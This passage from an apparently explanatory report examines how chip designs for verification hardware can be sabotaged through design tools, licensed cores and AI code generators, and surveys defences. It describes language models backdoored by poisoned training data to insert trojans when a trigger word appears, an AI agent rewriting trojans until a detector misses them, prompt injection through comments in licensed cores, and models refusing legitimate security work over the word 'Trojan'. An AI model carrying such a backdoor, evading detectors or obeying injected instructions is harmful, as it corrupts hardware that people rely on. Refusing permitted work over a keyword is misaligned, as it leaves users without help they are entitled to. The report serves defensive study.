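An employee acting alone has much of the same access but has to get the change past colleagues. *Lost in Translation* (Solt and Razavi, 2025) studies a similar case, in which a malicious contributor works on a chip design or on one of the tools that process it. In the main example, the contributor exploits existing bugs in the tools without altering the tools themselves. The contributor writes a small piece of RTL that should always output 0, but a buggy tool translates it into a circuit that outputs 1. This output activates a back door. Anyone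 who analyses the source correctly will conclude that the back door can never open, yet it is open in the circuit the tool produces. Solt and Razavi hid a back door this way in their own copy of CVA6, an open-source processor.

*Lost in Translation* searched for usable bugs by generating random circuits and looking for cases in which different simulators disagreed. It found 31 new bugs, 20 of them translation errors. All four of the open-source tools tested (Icarus Verilog, CXXRTL, Verilator and Yosys) had translation errors. An insider could plant a bug like this, and a colleague who found it would probably take it for a mistake, since honest tools contain plenty of them. The best protection is to run the same source through tools written by different people, as was done to find these bugs.

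### Outside code in the tools

Design tools contain a lot of code that their makers did not write. Cadence, a design-tool vendor, acknowledged in its annual report for 2024 that open-source software in its products could introduce vulnerabilities. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines how an attacker might use such outside code to reach a chip.

They began with ten open-source tools that cover most of the design flow: LegUp and Bambu for high-level synthesis, SymbiYosys for verification, Yosys and ABC for logic synthesis, Magic and Qrouter for layout, OpenTimer for timing, and Fault and Atalanta for testing. They recorded which files and other programs each tool used and what privileges it needed. None needed administrator rights or opened a network connection. By their count, 80% could run external scripts or call other programs, and most had no built-in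 protection such as checks on their input.

A closer look at the libraries in several of these tools found that more than 90% of Yosys was outside code. The paper describes this figure once as a share of the Yosys binary and once as a share of the functions in yosys-abc, a companion program. The second version is much less surprising, because yosys-abc is a copy of ABC, a logic optimiser that a different team wrote. The same count puts the outside code in ABC itself at 0%. Under either reading, somebody who can alter ABC can alter the circuits that Yosys produces. Yosys also loads libraries when it runs, and 62% of those come from third parties. Some of the libraries in these tools had not been updated for more than ten years.

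Hashmat and colleagues then wrote a rule-based model to list the possible attacks. An attack path in the model has five parts:

- how the attacker gets into the software supply chain
- what control over the software this gives
- what the attacker can then do to the chip design
- the design stage at which it happens
- whether it harms the design's secrecy, its correctness or the availability of the tools

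The researchers took the categories from nine earlier papers and marked which ones could follow from which. A program then listed all 717 paths that these rules allowed. It rated a path as highly feasible only if the study of real tools had covered the relevant design stage and had produced strong evidence for the path's first two parts and at least partial evidence for the third. The program rated 60 paths high, 346 medium and 311 low. A low rating means that the researchers had little evidence for the path, not that the attack is impossible.

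The 717 paths are the output of a model, and nobody has demonstrated them as attacks. The total also depends on how finely the researchers divided their categories, since splitting one design stage into two would add paths without adding danger. The ratings are more informative than the total. Hardware trojans and back doors form the largest class, with 216 paths, but none of them is among the 60 rated high. Of those 60, 32 abuse access or disrupt the tools, and 28 tamper with the design in other ways.

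Hashmat and colleagues carried out three of the attacks, all on Yosys. In one, a doctored version of a common decompression library copied the chip design to another file while Yosys was reading it. In another, a doctored file-opening function gave Yosys an empty or fake design instead of the real one. The third added a line to the design as Yosys read it. The line referred to a nonexistent gate, so the netlist was malformed and later design stages failed.

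An engineer would soon notice the last two. The third attack comes closest to a trojan, because a library that can add a meaningless line could also add a working one, much as the malicious scripts of Roy and colleagues edited the Verilog just before synthesis. The researchers did not try this, and they installed the doctored libraries on their own computer, so the experiments do not test whether an attacker could get a real project or vendor to accept such a library.

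The third attack replaced a function in the standard C library, which many programs use to read files. If the equivalence checker runs on the same computer, the doctored function could also alter what the checker reads, even if the checker opens the auditor's own copy of the source. The checker therefore needs a separate computer with its own copies of such libraries.

Chip designers also depend on another kind of library, the one a synthesis tool works from. *SynFuzz* (2025), a study of synthesis bugs, considers a case in which a supplier corrupts this library and so makes a legitimate tool go wrong.

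### Design files that attack the tool

An outsider can also attack the computer running a design tool through the files the tool reads. *HeisenTrojans* (Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues, 2023) describes a design file that produces an ordinary circuit but exploits a bug in the tool that opens the file. Verifying the circuit doesn't reveal the attack, because the circuit itself has no flaw.

They looked for such bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs until it crashes. They found 37 distinct bugs in six open-source tools (Yosys, ABC, Icarus Verilog, Verilator, the waveform viewer GTKWave and the solver Z3) and judged 12 of them exploitable. They turned one into a complete attack on a synthesis tool, which they did not name because its developers had not yet fixed the bug. The tool miscalculated how much space was left in a block of memory, so a carefully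 written design file could overwrite nearby data and take control of the program. In the demonstration, the attack only printed a harmless message.

Mavurapu and colleagues noted that taking over the whole computer would require a second flaw, in the operating system. An attacker who only wants to alter a chip may not need that second flaw, because the tool runs with the engineer's permissions, which normally allow changes to the engineer's design files.

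The malicious file could arrive inside a licensed core, perhaps an encrypted one, or be hidden among the millions of lines of a large design. Even a core with no trojan in it could therefore corrupt the tools that process everything else. A design house could first open each core on an isolated computer and erase that computer afterwards. Mavurapu and colleagues did not test commercial tools because fuzzing is slow and unreliable without the source code.

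### Language models as compilers

Engineers have begun to use large language models to write RTL from a description in English. Like a compiler, such a model translates a description of what a circuit should do into a more detailed one. But engineers can prove that a netlist matches its RTL because RTL has a defined meaning, which an English description lacks. The model can also produce different circuits from the same description. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, a survey by Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), cites a study that changed only the settings that control how a model picks its words. For the same model, the share of circuits that passed their tests differed by up to 25.5 percentage points between the best and worst settings.

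An attacker can corrupt a model through its training data, without touching its software. To specialise a model in RTL, developers train it on thousands of descriptions paired with circuits, often from public code repositories. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger word in the description with a flaw in the circuit. The trained model writes normal RTL until a user's request contains the trigger. Knechtel and colleagues describe an attack called RTL-Breaker, which uses trigger words that are rare in the training data, such as "secure" or "robust". The triggered model may add a trojan or replace a fast adder with a slow one that gives the same answers. People specifying a verification chip would be quite likely to use the word "secure".

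In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by poisoning 5% of the training data for three open models with about seven billion parameters each. They used three kinds of trigger: the meaningless string "cf", the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security". The flaw was a two-line addition that copies the circuit's input into a hidden register, where an attacker might be able to read it through a side channel such as power consumption. It doesn't change the outputs, so the circuit passes its functional tests.

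With no defence, the models inserted the flaw in about 89% of the circuits they generated from prompts containing a trigger. This was measured on VerilogEval, a standard set of 156 design problems. In one of the models, poisoning 1% of the training data, roughly 120 of 12,000 examples, still produced the flaw 45.5% of the time. Larger models were more susceptible. In one family, the attack's success rate rose from about 79% at half a billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion.

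### Two defences from 2026

Yang and colleagues' defence works while the model is writing. A small second model first reduces the request to what the circuit must do. "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter", for instance, becomes "8-bit synchronous counter". The main model then scores every possible next word twice, once from the full request (call the score f) and once from the reduced request (k). It chooses the next word using the combined score

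k + e^(−βD) × (f − k)

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores and β sets the strength of the defence. If the two requests lead to nearly the same scores, D is close to zero and the model follows the full request. If a trigger changes the scores a great deal, D is large and the model falls back on the reduced request.

This cut the attack's average success rate to 2.16% on VerilogEval and 1.39% on ResBench, a second set of 56 problems, though another table in the paper implies 2.6% on ResBench for the same setting. The models solved at least as many problems as before. Yang and colleagues also argue that a stronger trigger cannot get around the defence. If the trigger shifts the scores by Δ, the part that remains is Δe^(−βΔ), which never exceeds 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at their chosen β of 1.5. This assumes that D is about as large as Δ. But D averages over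 the whole vocabulary, so a trigger that strongly affects only a few words would barely raise D, and more of the shift would remain.

The defence also relies on the trigger being in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function. An attacker could instead use a phrase that looks like a real requirement, such as a request to handle one input value differently, and the small model would probably keep it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not test such triggers. They also tried discarding the written request and generating circuits from the list of inputs and outputs alone. This stopped every attack, but the share of problems solved fell from 46% to 17%.

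In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) try to repair the poisoned model itself. The defender first trains a small model, the teacher, on 5,000 trusted examples. The defender then trains the suspect model on trusted examples, pushing its outputs and internal representations towards the teacher's. The defender does not need to know the trigger. The table shows the main results, each with the most effective teacher. "Problems solved" refers to VerilogEval.

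| Model | Attack success, poisoned | Attack success, repaired | Problems solved: original / poisoned / repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91% | 16% | 32% / 19% / 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94% | 18% | 42% / 18% / 44% |
| CodeV-R1 | 68% | 16% | 57% / 29% / 31% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 18% | 36% / 21% / 40% |

With smaller teachers, attack success after repair was as high as 32%. A variant of the training method lowered it to 9% for the first model. Much of the benefit came from further training on clean examples, which alone cut the first model's rate from 91% to 30%. Trojans that change what the circuit does were the hardest to remove.

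The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Rezakhani and colleagues used 8,000 trojaned examples out of 10,000, far more than an attacker could expect to slip into somebody else's data, though a dishonest model supplier could use any number. Their poisoned models also became noticeably worse at ordinary problems, which a buyer might spot. Yang and colleagues poisoned far less data, and their models showed no such decline. They counted an attack as successful when the one known flaw appeared, while Rezakhani and colleagues had another language model judge whether each circuit contained a trojan. Even the lowest of these rates would be too high for a verification chip, because a single trojan in the right place is enough to compromise it.

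### Reviewing what a model writes

Language models have a big advantage over synthesis tools for auditors because they write source code. If the audit takes place after the model has finished, any trojan is in the text that the auditors read. They can treat the model like an engineer they don't trust and leave it out of the trusted base. The two-line flaw in Yang and colleagues' experiments would look odd to a careful reader because it stores a copy of the input in a register that nothing else in the circuit uses, and tells the synthesis tool not to remove that register. A corrupted synthesis tool, by contrast, inserts its trojan after the audit, in a netlist that nobody reads.

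Review can still fail because a model can produce RTL faster than people can read it, and a well-made trojan may look like ordinary logic. Automatic detectors help, but attackers can test trojans against them and revise the ones that are caught. A survey by Knechtel and colleagues reports that the detector TrojanLoC scored 99% on a combined measure of missed trojans and false alarms. In another system, TrojanGYM, an AI agent repeatedly rewrote trojans until a different detector missed them, and it succeeded 83% of the time. The survey also describes a competition in which people with little hardware experience used AI to insert serious trojans, so the number of capable attackers is probably growing.

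The advantage disappears when an AI agent also works on the later stages. An agent that writes synthesis scripts or edits the netlist has the same access as a malicious script, and an audit of the RTL will not cover what it does. Knechtel and colleagues regard prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker, as a fundamental weakness of such systems. A comment in a licensed core could carry such instructions. The models' safety training offers little protection. In one benchmark, models refused legitimate security work because the request contained the word "Trojan", but helped with attacks phrased as routine engineering changes.

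### AI agents in commercial chip design

Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that by late 2026 the major vendors Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens were all selling agents for this work, largely built on Nvidia's technology. The companies differed in how autonomous they claimed the agents were, but all of the agents still depended on older tools. The conventional synthesis and checking programs therefore remain in the trusted base, and the agents add to it wherever nobody checks their work.

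Synopsys's newest product, Autopilot, has seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models, and was due for general release by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). On Cadence's earnings call of 26 October, analysts were still asking how much of the company's growth came from AI agents (Hsiao, 2026, *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI*). These reports show that agents were on the market, but not what share of commercial chips depended on them.

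Some design houses, the kind Rezakhani and colleagues had in mind, may prefer to run a smaller model on their own computers to keep their designs private and avoid cloud fees. A specialised model from an outside supplier often comes with no reliable record of its training data, so the buyer cannot rule out poisoning.

### The record of real sabotage

Researchers carried out all the attacks on design tools described so far. In 2023 Mavurapu and colleagues wrote that they believed theirs was the first paper to report a complete attack on a design tool. The real incidents that Hashmat and colleagues cite involved other kinds of software. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders planted malicious code in updates to a network management product. In 2024 a trusted contributor to xz-utils, a project that maintains a widely used compression library, was found to have planted a back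 door in the library. Concern about sabotaged chip design tools is therefore based on laboratory demonstrations and comparison with incidents like these, not on a documented case.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it has never happened. An attacker could send the altered tool to a single customer, and the trojan might never activate during testing. Commercial tools are closed, so outsiders cannot look for changes in the source code, and a company or government that found a trojan might have good reasons not to disclose it. Even a visible symptom may not lead to the cause, as the growth of Thompson's compiler at Bell Labs showed.

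The absence is evidence against crude, widespread sabotage. If a popular synthesis tool added gates to everybody's designs, those designs would fail routine equivalence checks at many companies. The absence is much weaker evidence against an attack on one carefully chosen chip, and a verification chip would be an obvious target.

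## Licensed circuit blocks that the buyer cannot fully inspect

Comparing the gates with the source cannot expose a trojan that arrived inside a licensed core. Someone has to examine the core itself, and how much of it they can inspect depends on the form in which the seller delivers it.

### What the buyer receives

*How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes soft, firm and hard cores. A soft core is register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which the buyer can synthesise for many manufacturing processes. A firm core is a netlist. A hard core is a finished layout for one process, and manufacturers commonly supply it as a black box. On an FPGA, "hard core" means circuitry that the manufacturer has built into the device, so the buyer can only switch it on and configure it. Sellers can also encrypt soft and firm cores so design tools can read them but people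 can't.

| Form | What the buyer can examine | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Every line, by reading, simulation, automatic search or proof | Nothing, though a well-made trojan may survive the reading |
| Netlist | Every gate and wire, mostly by automatic search | Usually the engineers' names, comments and structure |
| Layout | The shapes, from which software can extract a netlist | The same as for a netlist, and everything if the seller withholds the shapes |
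| Encrypted RTL or netlist | How the core behaves in simulation | The contents |

Some sellers of hard cores withhold the block's layout. They give the buyer an outline with the positions of the pins, and the factory inserts the real layout after the buyer submits the design. The buyer can check only a simulation model of the block, which the same seller wrote.

Documentation does little to make up for what the buyer cannot inspect. In an opinion article, *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security*, Oberg (2024) complains that vendors often supply no evidence of security with their cores.

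### Encrypted cores

The usual way to encrypt a core follows IEEE 1735, a standard that engineers often call P1735, the name of its draft. It works like this:

1. The seller encrypts the core with a fresh session key, using the AES cipher.
2. The seller encrypts the session key separately for each tool vendor whose products may open the core, using that vendor's public key.
3. The seller attaches a list of rights, such as which internal signals the buyer may see during simulation.
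4. The buyer's design tool contains the vendor's private key. It recovers the session key, decrypts the core in the computer's memory and is supposed to enforce the rights.

Speith and colleagues point out that the standard treats the buyer as a potential thief. It protects the seller's design from copying but does much less to protect the buyer from a tampered core. In the 2014 edition, a checksum computed with the session key covers the list of rights but not the circuit itself, so a tool cannot reliably detect changes to the encrypted circuit.

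In *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice* (2017), Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues found that an attacker could recover a whole encrypted core without the key. One of their methods, a padding-oracle attack, exploits the design tool's error messages. AES encrypts text in blocks of 16 bytes, so the seller's software pads the last block to full length. If the tool reports bad padding differently from other errors, an attacker can submit thousands of slightly altered files, note which error each one produces, and work out the text one byte at a time. Another attack similarly uses the tool's error messages about incorrect Verilog or VHDL (another RTL language).

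An attacker can also change the core. The standard used a mode of AES called cipher block chaining, in which flipping a bit of one encrypted block flips the corresponding bit of the next block after decryption. According to the official entries listed by SecurityWeek, some of the flaws let an attacker insert a hardware trojan by altering the encrypted text, or insert trojans in any core by replacing the encryption key. The research paper reported seven vulnerabilities, according to FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida. The US government's computer emergency team warned AMD, Intel, Synopsys, Cadence and other companies, and CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) made the problem public that November.

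Chhotaray and colleagues recommended authenticated encryption, which makes a tool reject any file that someone has altered without the key. Speith and colleagues showed four years later that this would not be enough, because the key is inside the design tool on the buyer's computer. They extracted 13 private keys from the tools of six vendors. Intel's and Cadence's tools each took about an hour, Lattice's three hours, Siemens's three days, Microsemi's a week and Xilinx's two weeks. A master's student and a doctoral student did the reverse engineering, with help from an experienced cryptographer on the keys that vendors had tried to disguise. With a vendor's key, the researchers could decrypt any core made for its tools, change it and encrypt it again. The tools would accept the altered core even with authenticated encryption, because it would have been encrypted with the right key.

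The vendors named in the 2021 paper acknowledged the findings and had fixed their tools or were working on fixes. IEEE authorised a revision of the standard in February 2018 and published the new edition in November 2023 (IEEE, 2023). Another revision is now under way. IEEE's public summary of the new edition does not list the flaws it corrects. A revision that requires better cryptography can fix the errors that Chhotaray and colleagues found. The other problem remains as long as the tool decrypts the core on a computer that the attacker controls, because the readable core has to be in that computer's memory while the tool works on it.

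Encryption serves the buyer poorly because it stops an honest auditor from reading the core but may not stop a skilled attacker from altering it in transit. A seller can make such changes detectable by signing the encrypted file with a key that never leaves the seller's premises. The buyer would then know that the core is the one the seller sent, but still not what is in it.

### The search for unused logic

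When the buyer has the RTL or the netlist, software can help look for trojans. Most methods start from the observation that a trojan must do almost nothing during testing, so its gates should look nearly useless.

The two-bit counter from the start of this report will serve as an example. Its clean logic for the high bit was

- next q1 = (not r) and (q1 xor (q0 and e))

where r is reset and e is enable. Suppose the seller adds a trojan that flips the result when eight data wires, t1 to t8, are all 1:

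- next q1 = [(not r) and (q1 xor (q0 and e))] xor (t1 and t2 and … and t8)

Suppose a trojan monitors eight wires and no test happens to set all of them to 1. A real trojan would monitor many more, but using eight keeps the arithmetic short.

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues introduced unused circuit identification (UCI) in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (2010). UCI looks for pairs of signals, one feeding into the other, that stay equal throughout the buyer's tests. Any logic between them acts like a plain wire in those tests. In the example, the bracketed part and the final result are equal in every test, so UCI flags the last xor gate. Hicks and colleagues then removed the flagged logic and had software do its job if the chip ever needed it, so a false alarm would slow the chip but not make its results wrong.

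A year later, a group that included some of the same people defeated UCI. In *Defeating UCI* (2011), Sturton, Hicks and colleagues searched small circuits for ones that hide a trigger even though no two of their signals stay equal during testing, and found a whole class of them. UCI misses these circuits because it depends on how the gates are connected, and an attacker can connect them differently.

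Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan (2013) built a tool called FANCI that calculates, without using the tests, how much each wire influences the signals that depend on it. The control value of a wire w on a signal z is the fraction of all combinations of values for z's other inputs in which flipping w also flips z.

For the clean counter, the control values on next q1 are as follows:

- q1 matters whenever r is 0, which is half the time, so its control value is 1/2.
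- r matters whenever the part in the inner brackets is 1, which is also half the time, so it too gets 1/2.
- q0 matters only when r is 0 and e is 1, which gives 1/4.
- e matters only when r is 0 and q0 is 1, which gives 1/4.

The average is 0.375. In the version with the trojan, these four wires keep their values, but t1 matters only when the other seven trigger wires are all 1. Its control value is therefore 1/2⁷, or about 0.008, and t2 to t8 have the same value. The average over all twelve wires drops to 0.13. With 40 trigger wires, each would have a control value of about one in 550 billion. FANCI flags signals with such low scores. A signal with many inputs has far too many combinations to list, so the tool estimates the values from a sample.

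*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes a 2013 contest that tested FANCI against people trying to beat it. University teams hid backdoors in designs of their own, and the defenders had three days to find them, with about an hour of manual work on each design. FANCI caught all the stealthy backdoors, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. It missed most of those that were active often, such as one that the reset signal turned on. FANCI leaves these to ordinary testing by design, since such testing should catch them, but testers tend to pay little attention to the reset and clock signals.

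FANCI also had trouble with designs that put a flip-flop between almost every pair of gates. The prototype treated flip-flops as barriers and mostly did not analyse the logic beyond them. The contest did not produce a stealthy trojan that fully exploited this weakness, but DeTrust did a year later.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues published VeriTrust, another successor to UCI, in 2013. It records which combinations of inputs the tests never exercised and allows the circuit's output to be anything in those cases. It then identifies which inputs the circuit still needs. In the example, the tests never set t1 to t8 all to 1. If the output in that case may be anything, the clean formula matches every test result without the eight trigger wires, so VeriTrust reports them as suspected triggers. Rearranging the gates does not help the attacker, because VeriTrust analyses the function that the gates compute.

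**DeTrust.** In *DeTrust* (2014), Zhang, Yuan and Xu, who had worked on VeriTrust, showed how trojans could evade both tools. To evade FANCI, the trojan spreads its trigger over several clock cycles. In the counter, four AND gates could combine the eight wires in pairs and store the results in flip-flops. Two more gates combine those results in the next cycle, and one last gate combines them in the cycle after. Each input of an AND gate has a control value of 1/2, higher than that of the clean counter's enable wire. The stored result of the last gate flips next q1 every time it is 1, so its control value is 1. This raises the average for next q1 to 0.5, which makes the counter with the trojan look less suspicious by this measure than the clean one.

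DeTrust uses a different method against VeriTrust, which looks for inputs that serve only as triggers. It mixes the trigger with signals that also do ordinary work, so no input is unnecessary. Defenders can analyse several layers of flip-flops together, but each extra layer adds inputs and slows the analysis, and the attacker can add layers too.

### False alarms, and the methods since

The original FANCI paper reported that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of wires in most of its test designs. At a rate of half a percent, a block with a million wires would leave 5,000 for people to investigate. Circuits without trojans contain plenty of logic that rarely does anything, such as error handling and test modes. Waksman and colleagues also expected that an attacker might fill a core with such harmless logic to hide the trojan among false alarms, although no team in the contest tried it.

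Missed trojans are a worse problem for a verification chip, and published success rates can be misleading about them. Researchers mostly test their detectors on a public collection of sample trojans. Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2017) described a far larger class of possible trojans and argued that the public samples represent only a small part of it. A detector that catches every sample may be fitted to those samples and miss other trojans.

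More recent detectors, such as TrojanLoC, use machine learning. In January 2026, a workshop of companies, researchers and officials still counted scalable verification, including AI-assisted analysis and formal methods, among five priorities for hardware security, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026). (NIST is the US standards agency.)

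These tools are still worth running. They are cheap compared with a human audit, they make an attacker's work harder, and the wires they flag give a reviewer a good place to start. But a seller can keep adjusting a trojan until none of the tools flags it, much as TrojanGYM's AI agent did with one detector. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a core from a capable and hostile seller is free of trojans.

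### Cores that come with a proof

Love, Jin and Makris proposed in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (2012) that the seller of a core should also supply a proof that the core has certain properties. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing what a trojan looks like. This is related to the proof-carrying hardware that Wiersema describes, but it applies to the RTL of a core instead of a finished bitstream.

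The buyer and seller agree on a list of properties and write them in a formal language. The seller translates the RTL into the language of Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and proves each property. The buyer receives the RTL and the proofs, repeats the translation and uses Coq to check that each proof is valid for this core and these properties. As in Wiersema's method, the seller does the slow work of finding the proofs and the buyer only checks them. The trusted base consists of the list of properties, the translation, the proof checker and the computer that runs the last two.

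The list is the weak point. Suppose the buyer of the two-bit counter asks for proofs of two properties:

- If reset is on, the next count is 0.
- If reset and enable are both off, the count stays the same.

A counter that normally works but skips from 1 to 3 after a secret signal satisfies both properties. The seller can therefore supply valid proofs, and the buyer will accept a trojan. The buyer can prevent this by adding a third property, that the count goes up by one (and from 3 back to 0) when enable is on and reset is off. Together, the three properties determine the next count in every case, so a trojan cannot alter the count without violating one of them.

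Three lines are enough to list a counter's properties, but a complete list for a processor could be as long as the processor's source code and just as hard to review. In practice, buyers would choose a few important properties. For a cipher core, they might require that the secret key never reaches an output except through the encryption. Jin and Makris worked on proofs of this kind, which track where secret data can flow. Such a proof would not rule out a trojan that shuts the core down on a certain date. Even a complete description of a core's outputs leaves out its power consumption, and the hidden register in Yang and colleagues' experiments would not violate such a description.

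For a verification chip, both states would have to agree on the list of properties, and each would have a reason to look for missing ones. This scrutiny is probably the best protection available against an incomplete list, but it requires engineers on both sides who understand the core well and have access to its RTL, which many sellers want to keep secret.

### Proving that a secret core is correct

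A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without showing why. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) applies this to licensed cores. Its system, ZK-CEC, lets a vendor prove that a secret circuit matches a public specification for every possible input. Earlier privacy-preserving methods could only show simulation results, which would miss a trojan with a rare trigger.

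The vendor begins with the claim that some input makes the secret circuit and the specification give different outputs, and shows that this claim leads to a contradiction. It is written as a long list of clauses, each of which joins a few statements with "or". From "x or a" and "not x or b", for example, it follows that "a or b". The vendor combines clauses in this way until nothing is left, which means that the original claim was false. (The next section explains how two circuits become one such problem.)

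To keep the circuit secret, the vendor commits to each clause. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the buyer can't read it and the vendor can't change what is inside. The clauses take the form of polynomials. If the code number of a statement s is φ(s), then the clause "a or not b" becomes

(X − φ(a)) × (X − φ(not b))

Two different polynomials almost never have the same value at a random point. The buyer can therefore pick a random point and check that the hidden clauses fit together as the proof requires, without learning what they are.

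A dishonest vendor could try to cheat by hiding both "x" and "not x" among the secret clauses. This contradiction would let the vendor "prove" anything. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues also require the vendor to open the envelopes that contain the public specification, show that the secret clauses don't contradict each other, and show that those clauses share only the circuit's inputs and outputs with the specification.

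These checks seem to leave a gap because they show only that the secret clauses can all be true for at least one input, whereas a real circuit's clauses can all be true for every input. A vendor could apparently add a clause that rules out the trojan's trigger value. The clauses would still be consistent and the proof would succeed, but it would cover only inputs for which the trojan stays inactive. The buyer could notice the extra clause once the vendor opens all the envelopes. Requiring a proof that every secret clause belongs to an actual gate should close the gap.

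#### Sizes and times

Shen and colleagues tested ZK-CEC on several dozen small circuits, with 80 gigabytes of memory for each party. The table shows some of the results. The faster version merges steps of the proof.

| Circuit | Clauses for the secret circuit | Steps in the proof | Time | Time, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit adder | 58 | 1,225 | 3.3 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 8-bit floating-point multiplier | 354 | 10,828 | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
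| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 16,250 | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 100,619 | 7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 667,234 | 69 minutes | 24 minutes |
| AES substitution table | 700 | 236,862 | 83 minutes | 29 minutes |

An ordinary solver with access to the circuit checks the 4-bit multiplier in less than a hundredth of a second, so secrecy makes the check about 2,500 times slower. In the faster version, each extra bit made the check take eight or nine times as long, and at that rate an 8-bit multiplier would take more than a day. The check ran out of memory or time on larger circuits.

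The substitution table looks like the most useful result because every AES circuit needs one, but it has only eight input bits, so a simulation could try all 256 possible inputs. A proof has an advantage over simulation when a circuit has too many inputs to try, and proofs mostly can't handle those circuits yet. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing large designs into modules and proving each one separately.

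ZK-CEC handles only combinational logic, whose outputs depend solely on the current inputs. It can't verify a whole circuit with memory, such as the two-bit counter, although a vendor could prove that the gates between the flip-flops compute the right next count. Many trojans depend on memory, including all those that count clock cycles or wait for a sequence of inputs. Shen and colleagues think checking the logic between registers could extend the method to circuits with memory, but they have not done it.

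#### What the buyer learns, and when

The buyer learns how many clauses the circuit and the proof contain, the length of the longest clause, and the number of distinct signals in the proof, which reveals roughly how many gates the circuit has. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable because a vendor may want to advertise a small circuit. The faster version also reveals the lengths of the pieces that make up the proof. Shen and colleagues calculate that even for a 4-bit adder, these pieces could fit together in more than 89! (89 × 88 × 87 × ... × 1) ways. That is too many to try one by one, but a cleverer method might still reconstruct the circuit.

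The specification has to be public, so the vendor can protect only an efficient implementation of a known function. This works better for a cipher or a multiplier than for a core whose behaviour is itself a trade secret.

ZK-CEC also assumes an ordinary sale, so it keeps the design secret from the buyer only until then. Once the proof succeeds, the vendor opens the commitments, and the buyer pays and receives the design. An inspecting state that never saw a verification chip's design would also need evidence that the factory had built the committed circuit and not another one.

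### The US government's review process

The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets three levels of assurance for military electronics. A military programme chooses its level according to how much the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy took control of it, and how much the system depends on the chip. Between December 2022 and June 2023, the NSA issued a review process for licensed third-party cores at each level.

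HSToday's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DoD Microelectronics from Adversary Influence* describes the level 1 process as an engineering review for trojans in FPGA cores. Roza's *NSA DoD Microelectronics* reproduces its definition of third-party IP, which covers any function whose development the designer does not control. A free open-source core therefore needs a review just as a purchased one does.

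The review is one part of a longer procedure. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a guide to level 1 for FPGAs that the agency updated in May 2024, considers that an adversary might corrupt a core while the vendor is developing it, during delivery, or in storage at the buyer's design centre. It tells programmes to:

- buy from authorised vendors and distributors
- accept only source code that people can read, with no obfuscation
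- compare the hash of everything delivered, including installation scripts, with the hash that the vendor signed (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does)
- put the core and its hash under version control immediately, and check the hash again at later stages
- examine the core for malicious functions, following the separate review process.

The hashes detect changes made after the vendor signed the core. If the vendor is dishonest, or an intruder altered the core before the vendor signed it, only the last step can detect the trojan, and that step depends on the second. An encrypted core or a bare netlist or layout would fail the second step.

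In August 2026 the NSA extended the series to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips whose function is fixed at the factory. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the new catalogue has 18 threat categories, including design tools and third-party cores. So far the NSA has published only the lowest of three levels of advice for these chips. Rambus, which itself licenses circuit blocks, notes that the guidance mainly covers chips made from a single die and packaged alone. The leading AI chips combine several dies in one package, so much of the advice would need adapting for them.

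Level 1 is for attacks that need only one point of access, public technology and little money. A rival state that wanted to corrupt a verification chip could spend far more. If readable source code is the minimum defense against low-cost attacks, the designers of a verification chip should probably require at least that.

### Refusing closed cores, and what it would cost

The simplest rule for a verification chip would be to accept a core only if both states can read its RTL. All the other ways of checking a core have serious limits. Searches miss trojans designed to evade them, proofs cover only the listed properties, and zero-knowledge proofs work only for very small circuits. With the RTL, the two states can use all of these methods, read the code, simulate it with tools they choose, and later prove that the gates match it.

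Open source code also makes it harder to target one customer. A seller of closed cores can send a doctored copy to a single buyer, who has nothing to compare it with. If a core is public, both states can check that they have the same file as everyone else, and any other user who inspects the code could find a trojan in it.

The rule would be expensive, though, because designers buy cores to save years of work. They also buy them because the cores have already worked in other products, and a replacement written for the agreement would have new bugs. Some could be exploitable, and the bugs that Solt and Razavi found in design tools suggest that inspectors would struggle to tell an honest mistake from a planted one. Reviewing the RTL of a large core also takes specialists a long time, and they may need to repeat much of the work whenever the core changes.

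Some cores have no complete RTL to read. The circuits that send data between chips at high speed, or connect a processor to its memory, are partly analogue, and engineers design them as layouts for one manufacturing process. Inspectors could demand the layouts and circuit diagrams, but checking these takes different skills, and the methods in this section mostly don't apply. Standard cells and memory blocks usually come from the factory's process design kit, so even a chip with fully open RTL contains some closed parts. These cells and blocks are small and repetitive, so it is more realistic to check each type once and then confirm that the layout uses the checked version throughout.

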